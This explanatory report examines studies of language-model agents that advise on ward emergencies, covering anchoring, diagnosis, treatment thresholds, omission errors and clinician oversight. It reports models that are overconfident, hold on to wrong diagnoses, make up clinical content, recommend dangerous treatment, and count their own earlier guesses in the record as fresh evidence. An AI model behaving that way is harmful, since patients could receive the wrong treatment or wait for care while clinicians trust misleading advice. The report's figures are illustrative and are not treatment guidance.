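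AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' poor results to overconfidence. ICT Health's *Study* adds that models often failed to change their conclusions when the patient's information changed, and that some tuning meant to make models more helpful made them more overconfident. If so, a nurse can't rely much on an agent's confident tone to tell a strong inference from a guess.

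Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, since the members of a panel can share a mistaken habit, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the task resembles the ward agent's work more than a medical exam does, because the agent will spend most of its time deciding how much a new reading should change its assessment of the situation.

### Misleading first impressions

Anchoring means keeping an early explanation after new evidence counts against it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, tested for it with 54 difficult past cases, selected by emergency physicians at a Beijing hospital. In 24 of them, the initial findings were misleading. The researchers gave each case to six models three times, at least 24 hours apart. Two emergency physicians, who did not know which model wrote each answer,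 scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5. An answer failed if any of these three parts scored 3 or less.

On the 24 misleading cases, failure rates ranged from 6.9% for DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 26.4% for GPT-5.1. Training a model to reason at length did not reliably prevent anchoring, since GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, both reasoning models, had the two highest rates. But DeepSeek R1 did much better than DeepSeek V3.1, which shares its base model and failed in 22.2% of runs. The two differ mainly in their later training, which may affect the failure rate, though Liu and colleagues treat this only as an association.

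In one example of this error, a 76-year-old man had weakness on one side and slurred speech, which suggested a stroke caused by a clot. But his blood pressure differed between his arms and his D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, was raised. Together these findings pointed to a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, that had cut off blood flow to his brain and one arm. Drugs that treat clots help many stroke patients but could kill a patient with this tear. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 kept the diagnosis of a stroke caused by a clot and attributed the difference in blood pressure to a second condition, subclavian steal syndrome, in which a narrowed artery reduces blood flow to one arm.

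The second condition makes the story consistent, but a stroke together with an unrelated narrowed artery is less probable than a stroke alone. Under Bayes' rule, the agent has to compare that smaller probability with the chance of a torn aorta. A written explanation can leave out this comparison and still read well. The ward agent could make the same mistake by blaming the 81% on the clip and the heart rate of 128 on pain, without considering how often the two happen together.

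On the same patient, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave safe answers in two runs and a dangerous one in the third, when they dropped the diagnosis of a torn aorta and recommended drugs against clots. Across the study, 44 of 972 answers (4.5%) were dangerous, meaning that at least one of the three parts scored 2 or less. Of the 34 model-case pairs that produced a dangerous answer, 31 did so in only some runs. A hospital could therefore test the agent on a case, see a safe answer, and get a dangerous one from the same data the next day. Whether repeated answers can be used to measure confidence is a question for the design of safeguards.

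Liu and colleagues did not have doctors answer the same cases, so their study cannot show that doctors would have anchored less. The physicians chose the cases for their difficulty, so the 4.5% rate of dangerous advice is a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary patients. The exact ranking of the models is uncertain because each gave only 2 to 12 dangerous answers. Several of the models now have newer versions.

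### Carrying concern forward

All these tests used a fixed text, whereas the ward agent receives readings for hours. Under Bayes' rule, the probability after one observation becomes the starting point for the next, with an allowance for the chance that the patient has changed in the meantime. Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, tried a simpler way to carry concern forward. Their agent converts each hour's vital signs, mental state and urine output into three scores between 0 and 1: stability *S*, urgency *U* and the patient's remaining reserve *C*. It combines them into an "escalation pressure":

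*E* = 0.4(1 − *S*) + 0.4*U* + 0.2(1 − *C*).

The agent calls for more help when *E* reaches 0.6. One version of the agent had no memory, so *E* depended only on the current hour. Another smoothed the scores, weighting the new value 30% and the previous total 70%. A third added momentum, so a rise in concern tended to continue.

The researchers ran all three on synthetic ward patients. A language model wrote the patients' hourly readings, and the researchers added random noise to them. The largest jump in *E* between two readings averaged 0.38 without memory, 0.13 with smoothing and 0.22 with momentum. A more gradual rise could help staff see how long concern has been building, but it did not give them more time to respond. The time between the first sign of concern (*E* above 0.3) and the call for help averaged 2.5 hours without memory, 2.0 with smoothing and 2.3 with momentum.

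Smoothing can be dangerous when a patient deteriorates suddenly. In the version without memory, low oxygen, low blood pressure and fast breathing together give *E* = 0.68, which would trigger an immediate call for help. If a previously well patient developed all three in the same hour, the smoothed version would take about six hours to reach 0.6. The version with momentum was supposed to react faster to worsening than to improvement. Its published rule uses the faster rate whenever any of the three scores falls. But stability falls when vital signs worsen and urgency falls when they improve, so the faster rate would apply in both cases.

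The formula's result also depends heavily on the choice of inputs. With an oxygen saturation of 81% and everything else normal or assumed to be normal, *E* is only 0.24, well below the level for heightened vigilance. The formula omits heart rate and waveform quality, so the ward patient's heart rate of 128 makes no difference. Subaharan and colleagues used a language model only to write notes that matched the chosen action. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a language model tracks a patient over time, but it does show that memory alone does not make an inference sound.

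### Diagnosis from real emergency records

In 2024, Hager and colleagues found that the language models they tested diagnosed hospital patients less accurately than doctors did. Newer models have closed much of that gap, at least on written cases. On 70 difficult published cases, o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4. On five cases about what to do next, its median score was 89%, against 42% for GPT-4. But Brodeur and colleagues found that when o1-preview had only the first triage information, it included a median of 92% of the dangerous diagnoses, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or doctors included.

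The best evidence on incomplete records comes from the same study's experiment with emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 (the full version of o1-preview) and two senior internal medicine doctors the same text from the records of 76 patients at three stages: triage on arrival, assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and each doctor listed up to five possible diagnoses, and two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

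| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the two doctors was largest at triage, when the record held the least information. It found the diagnosis in nine more patients than one doctor and 13 more than the other. By admission, it was two patients ahead of the better doctor. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, argues in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

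Tests by Rao and colleagues of 21 models on 29 standardised cases seem to contradict this (summarised in Xi, 2026, *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*). Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement from the hospital group that led the research, says the models diagnosed well with comprehensive information but did worse at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that newer reasoning models improved only incrementally on earlier ones. Both sets of results can be true. In Boston, o1 also did worse with less information, and at triage it missed the diagnosis in 25 of 76 patients, though the doctors it was compared with missed more.

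The Boston scoring also set a lower standard than the ward agent needs to meet. A list of diagnoses earned full marks if the right one appeared anywhere on it. In the ward case, a list with both "pulmonary embolism" and "probe fault" would score well, but the nurse could not tell from it which was more likely. Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, points out in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions that the study did not analyse where or for whom the model fails. The model's errors might be concentrated in older patients or those with unusual symptoms, for example.

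### Who filtered the record

A more basic objection is that any written record already reflects a clinician's judgement. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Boston study, lists what the model received at triage: the patient's age, sex, vital signs and main complaint, a nurse's note, an urgency score and a presumptive diagnosis. A nurse had therefore met the patient, decided what mattered and written down a first guess at the diagnosis.

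A filter of this kind can do much of the inference. Suppose a nurse had looked at the ward patient and written "breathless, lips blue", and that such a note is 20 times as likely if the shortage of oxygen is real as if it is not. The chance of a real shortage would rise from 43% to 94%, and the agent would only need to read the note. The ward agent has no such note, because nobody has yet looked at the patient. Filtering can also mislead the model, which may anchor on a wrong first guess in the record.

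The Boston researchers also sampled only patients whom the hospital later admitted. Almost all of them presumably had something seriously wrong, so the model rarely had to recognise a false alarm, which is half of the ward agent's task.

Other studies filter the data even more. *Performance evaluation of large language models* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors on 154 patients at a hospital in Hangzhou. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 90.0% accuracy and the doctors 77.5%, with half marks for partly correct answers. But the researchers excluded patients with incomplete records and transcribed the rest into a structured form, including history, examination, tests and imaging, so the result provides little evidence of how the models would perform with missing data. The models' clearest advantage was in diseases of the lungs and airways,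 where DeepSeek-V3 scored about 87% and the doctors 63%. This is at least encouraging for a patient who may have pneumonia.

Simulated patients can give even stronger hints about the correct answer. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to judge the urgency of 1,000 cases, first from vital signs and other structured data and then with a conversation between nurse and patient added. With the conversations, GPT-5.2 rated 79.7% fewer patients as less urgent than they were. But another model had written each conversation after being given the correct urgency level, with instructions to make the most urgent patients barely respond and the least urgent ones mainly seek reassurance. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from these clues. The researchers had also removed nearly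 36,000 records with missing vital signs or triage details before choosing their cases.

Despite the filter, the Boston result is good evidence that a model can offer a useful second opinion on a written record, even an early and incomplete one. The doctors read the same text as the model, so the comparison was fair for that task, and many hospital decisions start from a nurse's note. But the doctors lacked their usual sources of information. At the bedside, they could have seen how hard a patient was breathing, and in the ward case they could have looked at the clip. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text and that existing models seem weaker with sounds and images.

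Evidence for the ward agent would have to come from data recorded before anyone reached the bed. Researchers could give an agent the monitor readings, time stamps and gaps in the data from the minutes before a nurse responded to real alarms, then compare the agent's stated probabilities with what the nurse found.

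## How the inference becomes advice, and what follows when it is wrong

The estimated chance that the ward patient is really short of oxygen is 43%. A nurse needs to know what to do, so the agent has to turn this estimate into a recommendation. The right recommendation depends on both the estimate and how much each possible action would help or harm.

### When to act

The standard method comes from the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the condition an action is meant to treat, *B* the benefit of the action to a patient who has the condition, and *C* its harm to a patient who does not. *B* and *C* are measured in the same units, relative to not acting.

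If staff act on many patients with the same *p*, they gain an average of *pB* per patient from those who have the condition and lose (1 − *p*)*C* from those who don't. Acting is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so staff should act when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

The threshold is low for an action that does a lot of good and little harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very likely. But they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

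Suppose calling the emergency team has a benefit of 50 if the ward patient is short of oxygen and a harm of 1 if not. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. A clot-dissolving drug could save a patient with a pulmonary embolism, but it can also cause serious bleeding, including in the brain. With a benefit of 15 and a harm of 10, the threshold for giving it is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. These values are invented, like all the numbers for the ward case.

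The drug treats only embolisms. If embolisms caused half of the real oxygen shortages in this situation, the chance of one would be half of 43%, or 21%. The agent should therefore advise calling the team but not giving the drug. An agent that treats the low oxygen as certain, and no longer considers that the clip may have slipped, would put the chance of an embolism at 50% and recommend the drug.

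| Action | Condition it is for | Threshold | Correct estimate | Estimate if low oxygen is taken as settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the emergency team | Real shortage of oxygen | 2% | 43% | 100% |
| Give the clot-dissolving drug | Embolism | 40% | 21% | 50% |

The mistake doesn't change the advice about the team, but it reverses the advice about the drug. In the earlier calculation, 112 alarms had both a fast heart rate and a poor waveform, and 24 of these would come from embolisms. Giving the drug to all 112 patients would gain 24 × 15 = 360 units and lose 88 × 10 = 880.

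*B* and *C* also vary between patients. Doctors mostly reserve clot-dissolving drugs for embolisms that have lowered the blood pressure, because the drugs do less good in other cases. If a new reading for the ward patient were normal, *B* might be only 5, which would raise the threshold to 67%. The old blood pressure reading therefore makes both the threshold and the probability of an embolism harder to estimate.

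The threshold for treatment should also reflect the patient's wishes. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. In the ward case, the drug's benefit of 15 is 25 minus 10 for bleeding, which can also happen to patients who have an embolism. For a patient who minds bleeding twice as much, the benefit falls to 5 and the harm rises from 10 to 20, so the threshold rises from 40% to 80%. But a patient with an oxygen saturation of 81% may be too ill to express a preference.

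*How do physicians decide to treat* reports that doctors often weigh benefit and harm by intuition. It says few use the formula because its thresholds have seemed implausibly different from the ones doctors actually apply. A language model doesn't necessarily use the formula either, and can write "consider a clot-dissolving drug" without anyone having chosen values for *B* and *C*.

### When a test comes first

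The formula assumes that no further test is available. Pauker and Kassirer included testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which uses two thresholds. Doctors should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test first if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

Suppose a lung scan finds 90% of embolisms and wrongly reports one in 5% of other patients, and that the trip to the scanner costs 0.5 units in delay and risk. If doctors give the drug only after a positive scan, the average gain is

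0.9 × 15*p* − 0.05 × 10(1 − *p*) − 0.5 = 14*p* − 1.

The average gain from giving the drug at once is 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10. Scanning first is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 7%, and better than giving the drug at once when *p* is below 82%. Both the correct estimate of 21% and the mistaken 50% therefore lead to a scan, which would usually expose the agent's mistake before anyone gave the drug.

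A wrong inference matters more when there is less time for tests, and in an emergency there may be no time for a scan. If the patient might collapse on the way to the scanner, and that risk counted as a loss of 5 units, scanning first would be best only for probabilities between 39% and 41%. An estimate of 50% would again lead to giving the drug without a scan.

If a nurse reseated the clip and the reading stayed low with a clean waveform, the chance of a real oxygen shortage would be 97%, and the chance of an embolism would be half that, about 49%. The mistaken agent gives almost the same chance of an embolism, 50%, before anyone has made this check, so it is in effect assuming the result.

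### Omission and commission

Recommending the drug for a patient with a slipped clip would be an error of commission, meaning harmful advice. An error of omission is a failure to advise something the patient needs, such as calling the team for a real shortage of oxygen. An agent can avoid all errors of commission by never recommending anything, so a test that counts only harmful recommendations would give it a perfect score. The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) avoids this problem by including a "do nothing" option and measuring the harm of inaction.

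The benchmark uses real questions that doctors wrote to specialists. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises its results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Written questions like these usually allow more time for a reply than an emergency does.

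*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models. Their average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while those for harm by commission were below 0.5 in four models and about 0.6 in the other two. However, the model that did the scoring, Claude Opus, was also one of the six tested and had the lowest score for omissions.

The way an agent handles missing data can also cause omissions. *CDR-Agent* (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for emergency departments that chooses published decision rules and runs them as code. One rule recommends a scan of the neck if the patient has any of five findings, including tenderness over the spine and intoxication. In the automated tests, the code marked any finding not mentioned in the notes as "false", so the result could be "Imaging not necessary" even if nobody had examined the patient's neck.

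The developers chose this default to stop the model from inventing findings that would lead to needless scans, and they say that in practice clinicians could supply the missing facts. The default reduces errors of commission but increases errors of omission. This may be reasonable when the threshold for action is high, but it is dangerous when the threshold is 2%.

### An agent treating simulated emergencies

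Most tests of medical language models end with a diagnosis. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, published by the Wharton School, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) had an agent treat virtual patients from start to finish. They connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a simulator for training clinicians. The agent received screenshots and lung sounds, and it could question the patient, order tests, give drugs and call specialists. The patient could get worse while the model worked out its next step, because the simulation kept running.

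The agent ran four cases (pneumonia, stroke, heart failure and low blood sugar) 60 times each. The researchers compared it with 14,691 runs from student accounts and with one experienced emergency doctor. The table covers the three cases set in an emergency room.

| Measure | Agent | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Average time | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Correct diagnosis | 82.8% | 83.6% |
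| Share of recommended conversation with the patient | 22% | 62% |

The doctor completed the pneumonia and stroke cases but ran out of time on the heart failure case, mostly because the menus were unfamiliar. The agent's harness operated the menus for it, which may partly explain why it was faster. On the two cases the doctor completed, the agent's tests cost an average of $660 and the doctor's an average of $346.

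In the pneumonia case, the agent completed 88% of runs and the students 78%, but the agent chose the right diagnosis in only 55% of runs, compared with the students' 94%. It often chose sepsis instead, reasoning that pneumonia had caused it. Meincke and colleagues consider this a sophisticated reading of the case. The agent gave antibiotics, oxygen and fluids, which treat both conditions, so the diagnosis made little difference to the patient. In the ward case, the choice between pneumonia and embolism matters much more, because a clot-dissolving drug does nothing for pneumonia.

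The researchers also say that the agent's confidence matched its accuracy, but their figures don't show how often the agent is right when it is 90% sure of its first choice, which a hospital would need to know. They report that when the agent gave the true diagnosis a probability above 60%, that diagnosis was its first choice 100% of the time. This has to be so, because every other diagnosis must then have a probability below 40%.

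All four virtual patients were ill, so the agent never had to recognise a false alarm. It carried out its own actions and checked each one on a new screenshot, whereas the ward agent can only advise a nurse, who may be busy or disagree, and it may never learn whether anyone followed its advice. The order of actions also varied, and only 3% to 8% of runs matched the most common sequence for the first ten steps. The order can matter in an emergency, for example if the agent gives oxygen before a scan in one run and after it in another.

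### Advice on treating strokes

Stroke treatment also involves clot-dissolving drugs, and doctors have to decide quickly. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises the case, reasons through four guideline-based steps, and then chooses between a clot-dissolving drug, mechanical clot removal, standard medical treatment and "not a stroke". The researchers tested it with models of different sizes on records from two Chinese hospitals and on published case reports.

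The table shows averages across the models, with and without the added steps, and the results for the best model, DeepSeek-R1. A hallucination here is content the model made up.

| Measure | Model alone | With the added steps | Best model with the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score out of 5 | 3.70 | 4.01 | 4.36 |
| Cases with a hallucination | 33.6% | 20.6% | 10.9% |
| Cases with an omission | 38.5% | 24.5% | 14.7% |

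Yan and colleagues suggest that the best model's error rates may be acceptable for decision support under a doctor's supervision. But its output still included made-up information in about one case in nine and left something out in about one in seven. Each affected case counts once, whether the error was trivial or could have killed the patient, so these rates can't be converted into a risk of harm.

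The study also had twelve doctors judge 161 new cases, some with the model's advice and some without. Their treatment decisions matched those of the hospital's specialist team in 88.6% of cases with advice and 73.1% without. Agreement rose most among junior doctors who did not specialise in stroke, from 60.0% to 84.6%. This is encouraging because hospitals often lack a specialist at night.

However, about 70% of the patients received standard medical treatment, so a doctor who always chose it would have scored close to the 73.1%. Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to withholding a clot-dissolving drug from a patient who needs it and giving one to a patient who may bleed. The threshold formula would weigh these errors differently.

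The researchers excluded cases with incomplete information or a competing emergency, both of which the ward agent has to deal with. They did not test the system in real time or measure what happened to patients. None of the four answers let the model wait for a missing fact, though the researchers recommend testing such an option.

### From a wrong inference to harm

If the ward agent mistakes a real shortage of oxygen for a clip fault, the patient may wait for treatment. Of the 112 alarms, 48 are real. An agent that advised a routine check in half an hour for all 112 would avoid 64 needless calls, saving 64 units, but would lose 48 × 50 = 2,400 units on the real alarms. The agent's explanation can add to the delay, because a nurse who reads "probable probe fault" may see to another patient first.

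If the agent wrongly advises giving the clot-dissolving drug, the patient may receive a treatment that does only harm. Staff can stop the infusion, but they can't remove the drug already given. The drug also makes later checks riskier. For example, the puncture for an arterial blood sample may bleed badly.

A needless call takes the emergency team away from other patients. At a threshold of 2%, the hospital accepts up to 50 needless calls for each patient who needs one. Under the formula, the nurse would call the team even if the reading became normal after the clip was reseated, because a 7% chance of a real shortage would remain. Few nurses would do this, which suggests that 1 is too low a value for the harm of a needless call. If the harm were 10, the threshold would be 17%, and a normal reading would be enough to avoid the call. If the team were already treating a cardiac arrest, the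 harm might be 50 and the threshold 50%, so the agent would have to advise another way of getting help, such as calling the ward doctor.

False alarms also reduce the benefit of true ones. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports that some systems have flagged a bowel movement as an emergency. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse, told Scientific American that his colleagues have trouble trusting their hospital's alerts. Suppose nurses at first respond promptly to 90% of the ward agent's calls, but to only 60% after many false alarms. About 14 more of the 48 patients with a real shortage would then wait, even though the agent's inferences were no worse. The formula omits this harm because it covers only one decision at a time.

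### Wrong assumptions about the room

Advice also depends on inferences about staff and equipment, and it can fail because these are wrong even when the agent has described the patient's condition correctly. The badge system places a nurse "near" the ward patient. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the nurse is at the bedside and a 40% chance that the nurse is behind the wall, and the agent sends its advice only to that nurse's phone. If a nurse behind the wall is busy with another patient and doesn't look at the phone, the chance that the patient is short of oxygen and nobody responds is 0.4 × 43%, or about 17%. The agent could reduce this danger by asking for a reply and alerting somebody else if none came within a few seconds.

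An oxygen supply that isn't working can mislead the agent about the patient. In one run of the Wharton simulation, the patient's saturation rose only from 89% to about 90% after the agent gave oxygen. The agent took this as evidence of worsening lung disease and switched to a stronger oxygen mask, which worked. On a real ward, an empty cylinder or a disconnected tube could produce the same poor response. An agent that assumed the supply was working might then treat the lack of improvement as further evidence for an embolism and advise the clot-dissolving drug when the patient only needed somebody to reconnect the tube.

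This kind of error is hard to correct from the data, because each failed treatment seems to confirm that the patient is very ill. Asking the nurse to check the flow of oxygen at the mask takes only a few seconds, so even a small chance of a fault justifies it.

### Errors that return through the record

An agent that helps write the record can later mistake its own guess for a fact. Suppose the ward agent writes "low saturation due to probe displacement" in a draft note, and a busy nurse signs it without reseating the clip. When the agent next reads the record, the sentence looks like a nurse's observation.

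The effect can be large even if the agent gives each reading of the note only moderate weight. Suppose it assumes the note is four times as likely to appear when the clip has slipped as when the shortage is real. Its estimate of the chance of a real shortage then falls from 43% to 16%. If the same sentence appears in a handover summary and again in a transfer note, and the agent counts each copy as new evidence, the estimate falls to 4% and then to 1%. This is below the 2% threshold for calling the team, although nobody has looked at the patient. The estimate should have stayed at 43%, because all three copies contain only the agent's original guess.

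The same problem can arise within a single piece of advice. In the stroke system, the later steps use a summary written in the first step, so a warning sign that the summary leaves out may never be considered in the final choice. Summaries improved the average accuracy of treatment advice by only 0.6 percentage points, though they helped more with classifying the cause of the stroke.

### The sepsis order in Nevada

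A case from St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, shows how an alert can become an order. Adam Hart, a nurse there, told Scientific American that he was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start fluids through a drip.

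Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear much fluid, and he warned that the usual large dose of fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard them and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

An earlier Euronews account, based on Associated Press reporting, ends differently. In that version, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor intervened. Both accounts rely on Hart, and neither includes medical records. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, and that AI supports its care teams' judgement and does not supersede it.

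Little is known about the software. Scientific American calls it an artificial-intelligence system, while Euronews refers only to the hospital's computer system. The AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page lists both the developer and the technology as unknown. None of these accounts shows that it was a language-model agent, and it may have been a risk score or a simple rule. The case is still relevant because a language-model agent's advice could pass through the same protocol and chain of command.

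The alert may have been right about sepsis, which is a common cause of very low blood pressure. The danger was in giving the usual treatment to a patient for whom it was much riskier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rapid fluids have a benefit of 20 for most patients with sepsis and a harm of 2 for those without it. Fluids are then justified when the chance of sepsis is above 9%. In a patient with failing kidneys, the benefit might fall to 4 and the harm rise to 16, raising the threshold to 80%. A 50% chance of sepsis would therefore justify the fluids for most patients but not for this woman. Hart recognised the difference when he saw her catheter.

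## How clinicians check advice under time pressure

Hospitals rely on checks like Adam Hart's in the Nevada sepsis case to stop an agent's errors before they reach patients. Clinician oversight means that an authorized nurse or doctor checks the advice, then accepts, changes or refuses it. This checking takes time and attention, which are scarcest during an emergency.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the ward agent sends a nurse this message: "Bed 12, saturation 81%, probable probe fault, recheck in 30 minutes." To check the advice properly, the nurse has to complete six steps.

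| Step | What it needs | How a crowded ward removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the advice | A message that reaches somebody free to respond | The nurse's hands are busy, or the phone has already buzzed ten times that hour |
| Understand it | Time to read which patient it concerns, what to do and why | The nurse reads half the message between two tasks |
| Compare it with independent information | A look at the patient, or a new measurement | The patient is in another room |
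| Decide | Authority, and sometimes a senior colleague | The senior doctor is at a cardiac arrest |
| Act | Free hands and working equipment | Another patient is using the only spare monitor |
| Tell others | A colleague who is listening, and a note in the record | The nurse writes the note two hours later, after the shift has changed |

The comparison exposes a wrong inference only if the information is new. A nurse who rereads 81% on the monitor learns nothing, because the agent used the same reading. On the earlier invented figures, the chance of a real oxygen shortage would still be 43%. Reseating the clip would change it to 97% or 7%, depending on the new reading, but somebody has to walk to the bed to do that, and on a busy ward even a ten-second look at a clip can be hard to fit in. People also defer more to software when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited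 in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

If a nurse completed each of the six steps 95% of the time and lapses were independent, the whole check would succeed 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At 85% per step, it would succeed only 38% of the time. Real lapses are not independent, because one missing colleague makes all the steps harder. Failed checks therefore probably cluster in the busiest hours.

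### A display for trauma teams

Few experiments have tested advice on emergencies under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did so for two decisions, whether a badly injured child needs a blood transfusion and whether the child needs neurosurgery.

The researchers first asked doctors at Children's National Hospital in Washington what a display should show. Of the 19 who replied, 17 wanted a recommendation, 15 wanted the probability that the child would need the treatment, and 15 wanted the patient data behind it. Only three wanted to know how well the software performed, although it is hard to judge how closely to check advice without knowing how often it is wrong.

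Nine emergency doctors then commented on draft designs. Some found a risk level hard to use by itself, and one said that "medium risk" would leave him asking whether the software recommended the treatment. Others worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation that stayed in the patient's record. The final display highlighted abnormal findings, used colour to show changes in vital signs, and left out injuries irrelevant to the two decisions. A second version added a risk level and a recommendation for each treatment.

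In the experiment, 34 doctors and one nurse practitioner from six US health systems worked online through 12 cases based on real patients. The researchers chose cases in which the need for treatment was borderline. Participants listened to a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds, much as a team leader would at the foot of the bed, and then had 30 seconds to finish their answers. Each person had no AI support in three cases, the information display in three, and the display with recommendations in six. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves so that three of every 12 were wrong. They warned participants that the system could make mistakes but did not say how often.

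The table shows how often the final answers were right, depending on whether participants settled on them during the report or after it.

| Support | Settled during the report | Settled after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The odds of a right decision (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without support, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.21 to 2.70. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so there may have been no effect. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports using a display with recommendations over no display, but it does not establish whether the recommendations themselves improved decisions.

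The timing is another reason for doubt. Recommendations appeared only when the report ended, and until then the two displays looked the same. Yet answers settled during the report were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in those with information alone. The 64% excludes wrong answers that people corrected after seeing a recommendation, but including them would lower it by only two or three points. Chance or differences between the cases may explain the rest of the gap.

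Neither display changed how long participants took. They gave about half of their first answers before hearing any findings from the physical examination. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. When they did see one, they seldom changed their minds. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after a correct recommendation. They kept a wrong answer in 51 decisions where the display recommended the right one, but switched to a wrong answer only twice after an incorrect recommendation, so ignoring good advice was a much bigger problem here than following bad advice.

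The ward agent would probably have more influence than this, whether helpful or harmful. The trauma doctors had usually formed an opinion before they saw the recommendation. The ward nurse may know nothing about the patient's saturation until the agent's message arrives, and will then read "probable probe fault" before seeing the patient. Asking people to decide before they see advice makes them less likely to accept it, but Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which this reduced acceptance of correct advice as well as wrong advice. Deciding first also takes time that a nurse may not have.

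Participants preferred recommendations to no support, but they differed in how they used them. Eighteen said they had taken the recommendations into account, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency doctor valued a conflicting recommendation even if it was wrong, because it made him stop and think. A surgeon found conflicting recommendations "discomfiting". A surgical trainee said they might be afraid to go against the AI on a real team, because they assumed its training reflected the best standard of care.

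### The AI Clinician simulation

Intensive care doctors were much better at spotting bad advice when nobody hurried them. The *Safety of the AI Clinician* project investigated how to assure software that recommends treatment for sepsis. It is one of 22 projects that Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed at the University of York in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors respond to such software. They used a mock intensive care room at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

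Each of the 38 doctors saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's recommended doses and could revise the choice. The researchers had written all the recommendations, making four safe and two unsafe, such as a large increase in the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

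The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where a doctor did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. The senior doctor would probably have stopped it, if one was available. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. On a night shift with one senior doctor for several wards, the 83% figure may be closer to what happens.

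In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, then accepted an unsafe recommendation that they had meant to stop. Two out of 38 is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a colleague can weaken a doctor's check as well as strengthen it.

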